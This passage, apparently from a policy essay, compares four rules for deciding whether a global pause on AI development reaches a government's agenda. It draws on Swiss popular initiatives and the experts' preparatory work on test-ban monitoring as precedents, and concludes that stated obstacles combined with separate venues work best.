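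Specialists deserve different amounts of deference on each of these criteria. An engineer's technical knowledge doesn't make her values better than a voter's, or her political forecasts reliable. Even political scientists may forecast poorly. Ron observes that in complex situations they can rarely use their models to confirm anyone's intuitions about feasibility with confidence. A panel of engineers can therefore reasonably exclude an inspection method that cannot work, but they would be less justified in excluding a pause because they expect politicians to oppose it.

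Specialists can also make an idea more technically feasible by working on it. A bare call for a pause would fail Kingdon's test, while MIRI's draft treaty does somewhat better because it specifies limits and procedures that others can check. Specialists who refuse to discuss an idea until it is technically feasible may prevent it from becoming so.

### Four ways to screen

Even if somebody has to screen policies, people can still choose the screening rule. The table applies four possible rules to a global pause. The 5% figure is only an example.

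| Rule | What would get a pause discussed | Who gains control |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed cut-off | An estimated chance of at least 5% | Whoever estimates the chance |
| A cut-off that falls as the stakes rise | A smaller chance, if the danger is great enough | Whoever estimates the stakes |
| A stated obstacle, with a condition for reopening | A change in the obstacle | Whoever judges whether it has changed |
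| Separate venues | Very little for exploration, but a workable plan for a decision | Whoever moves proposals from one venue to the other |

A fixed cut-off is simple, and nobody can get round it by exaggerating what is at stake. It suits a committee choosing among many routine bills. For a pause, however, the result depends heavily on the period considered. If the chance of an agreement were 1% in each year, the chance of one within ten years would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The pause would then fail a 5% cut-off over one year but pass it over ten.

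A cut-off based on probability also rewards officials for refusing to support a policy. A president who opposes a pause makes it less likely by saying so, and if he says so firmly enough, he pushes it below the cut-off and ends the debate. To prevent this, a deciding body could estimate how likely a policy would be to succeed if that body supported it. Congress would estimate the chance of a global pause with full American backing, without counting its own reluctance.

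Under a sliding cut-off, the required chance of success could equal 5 divided by the policy's value in some agreed unit, so a policy worth 100 units would need a 5% chance and one worth 1,000 units a 0.5% chance. In principle, this suits an AI pause better, because a small chance of avoiding a catastrophe deserves more attention than the same chance of a minor tax reform. But people disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, so the rule works only if members can agree on a rough figure for the stakes or let a sizeable minority's figure count. It also needs a minimum chance, to exclude proposals that rely on astronomical stakes to qualify.

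Stating an obstacle avoids the need for a probability. The body records why it is leaving the policy out and what would make it look again. For a pause, the record might contain these entries, with invented thresholds:

- **Verification.** The owners of about a million AI chips might remain untraced. Reopen if a census reduces this to 100,000.
- **Agreement.** China has not accepted any limit on training. Reopen if either government proposes a mutual limit.
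- **Political will.** The president opposes a slowdown. Reopen when a new president takes office, or after an AI disaster of a stated severity.

Opponents would have to choose an obstacle, which the opponent in Scott Alexander's dialogue never does, and others could check whether they were right. This would expose some of the errors that Southwood warned otherwise escape scrutiny. The president could not use the third entry, because it records only his own refusal.

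People outside the body that sets the agenda also need the power to force a debate. In Switzerland, 100,000 citizens can demand a national vote on a constitutional amendment. This led to a vote in 1989 on a proposal to abolish the army, which the government and parliament opposed. The proposal lost, but about 36% of voters supported it, and in 1992 voters approved a civilian alternative to compulsory military service. The first vote may have helped bring about the second, though support for civilian service was already growing. Voters reject roughly nine in ten of these initiatives, so much public attention goes to proposals that fail. Requiring more signatures would reduce the number of such votes but make it harder for poorly funded groups to get one.

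Under the remaining rule, specialists and citizens explore proposals in one venue while a government decides in another. Arms control offers a good precedent. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts to study how seismometers in different countries could together detect underground nuclear tests. By the time governments began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1994, the experts had spent years designing and testing a monitoring network. Governments could use the treaty's monitoring system because the experts had worked on the problem when a full ban was not yet politically feasible. But this technical preparation did not create the political will to bring the treaty into force. It has still not taken effect, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

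A similar group could work on how to inspect data centres even if no government had agreed to a pause. However, a government might refer a pause to experts to avoid considering it. This would be harder if the experts had to publish their findings by a fixed date and could request a hearing from the body that decides.

For a global pause, combining separate venues with a record of obstacles would work better than either cut-off, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the pause's chances or an agreed figure for the stakes. An American cabinet with a full calendar could leave a pause off this month's agenda, as long as it gave its reason, experts kept working on the obstacle, and Congress could bring the question back without the cabinet's permission.
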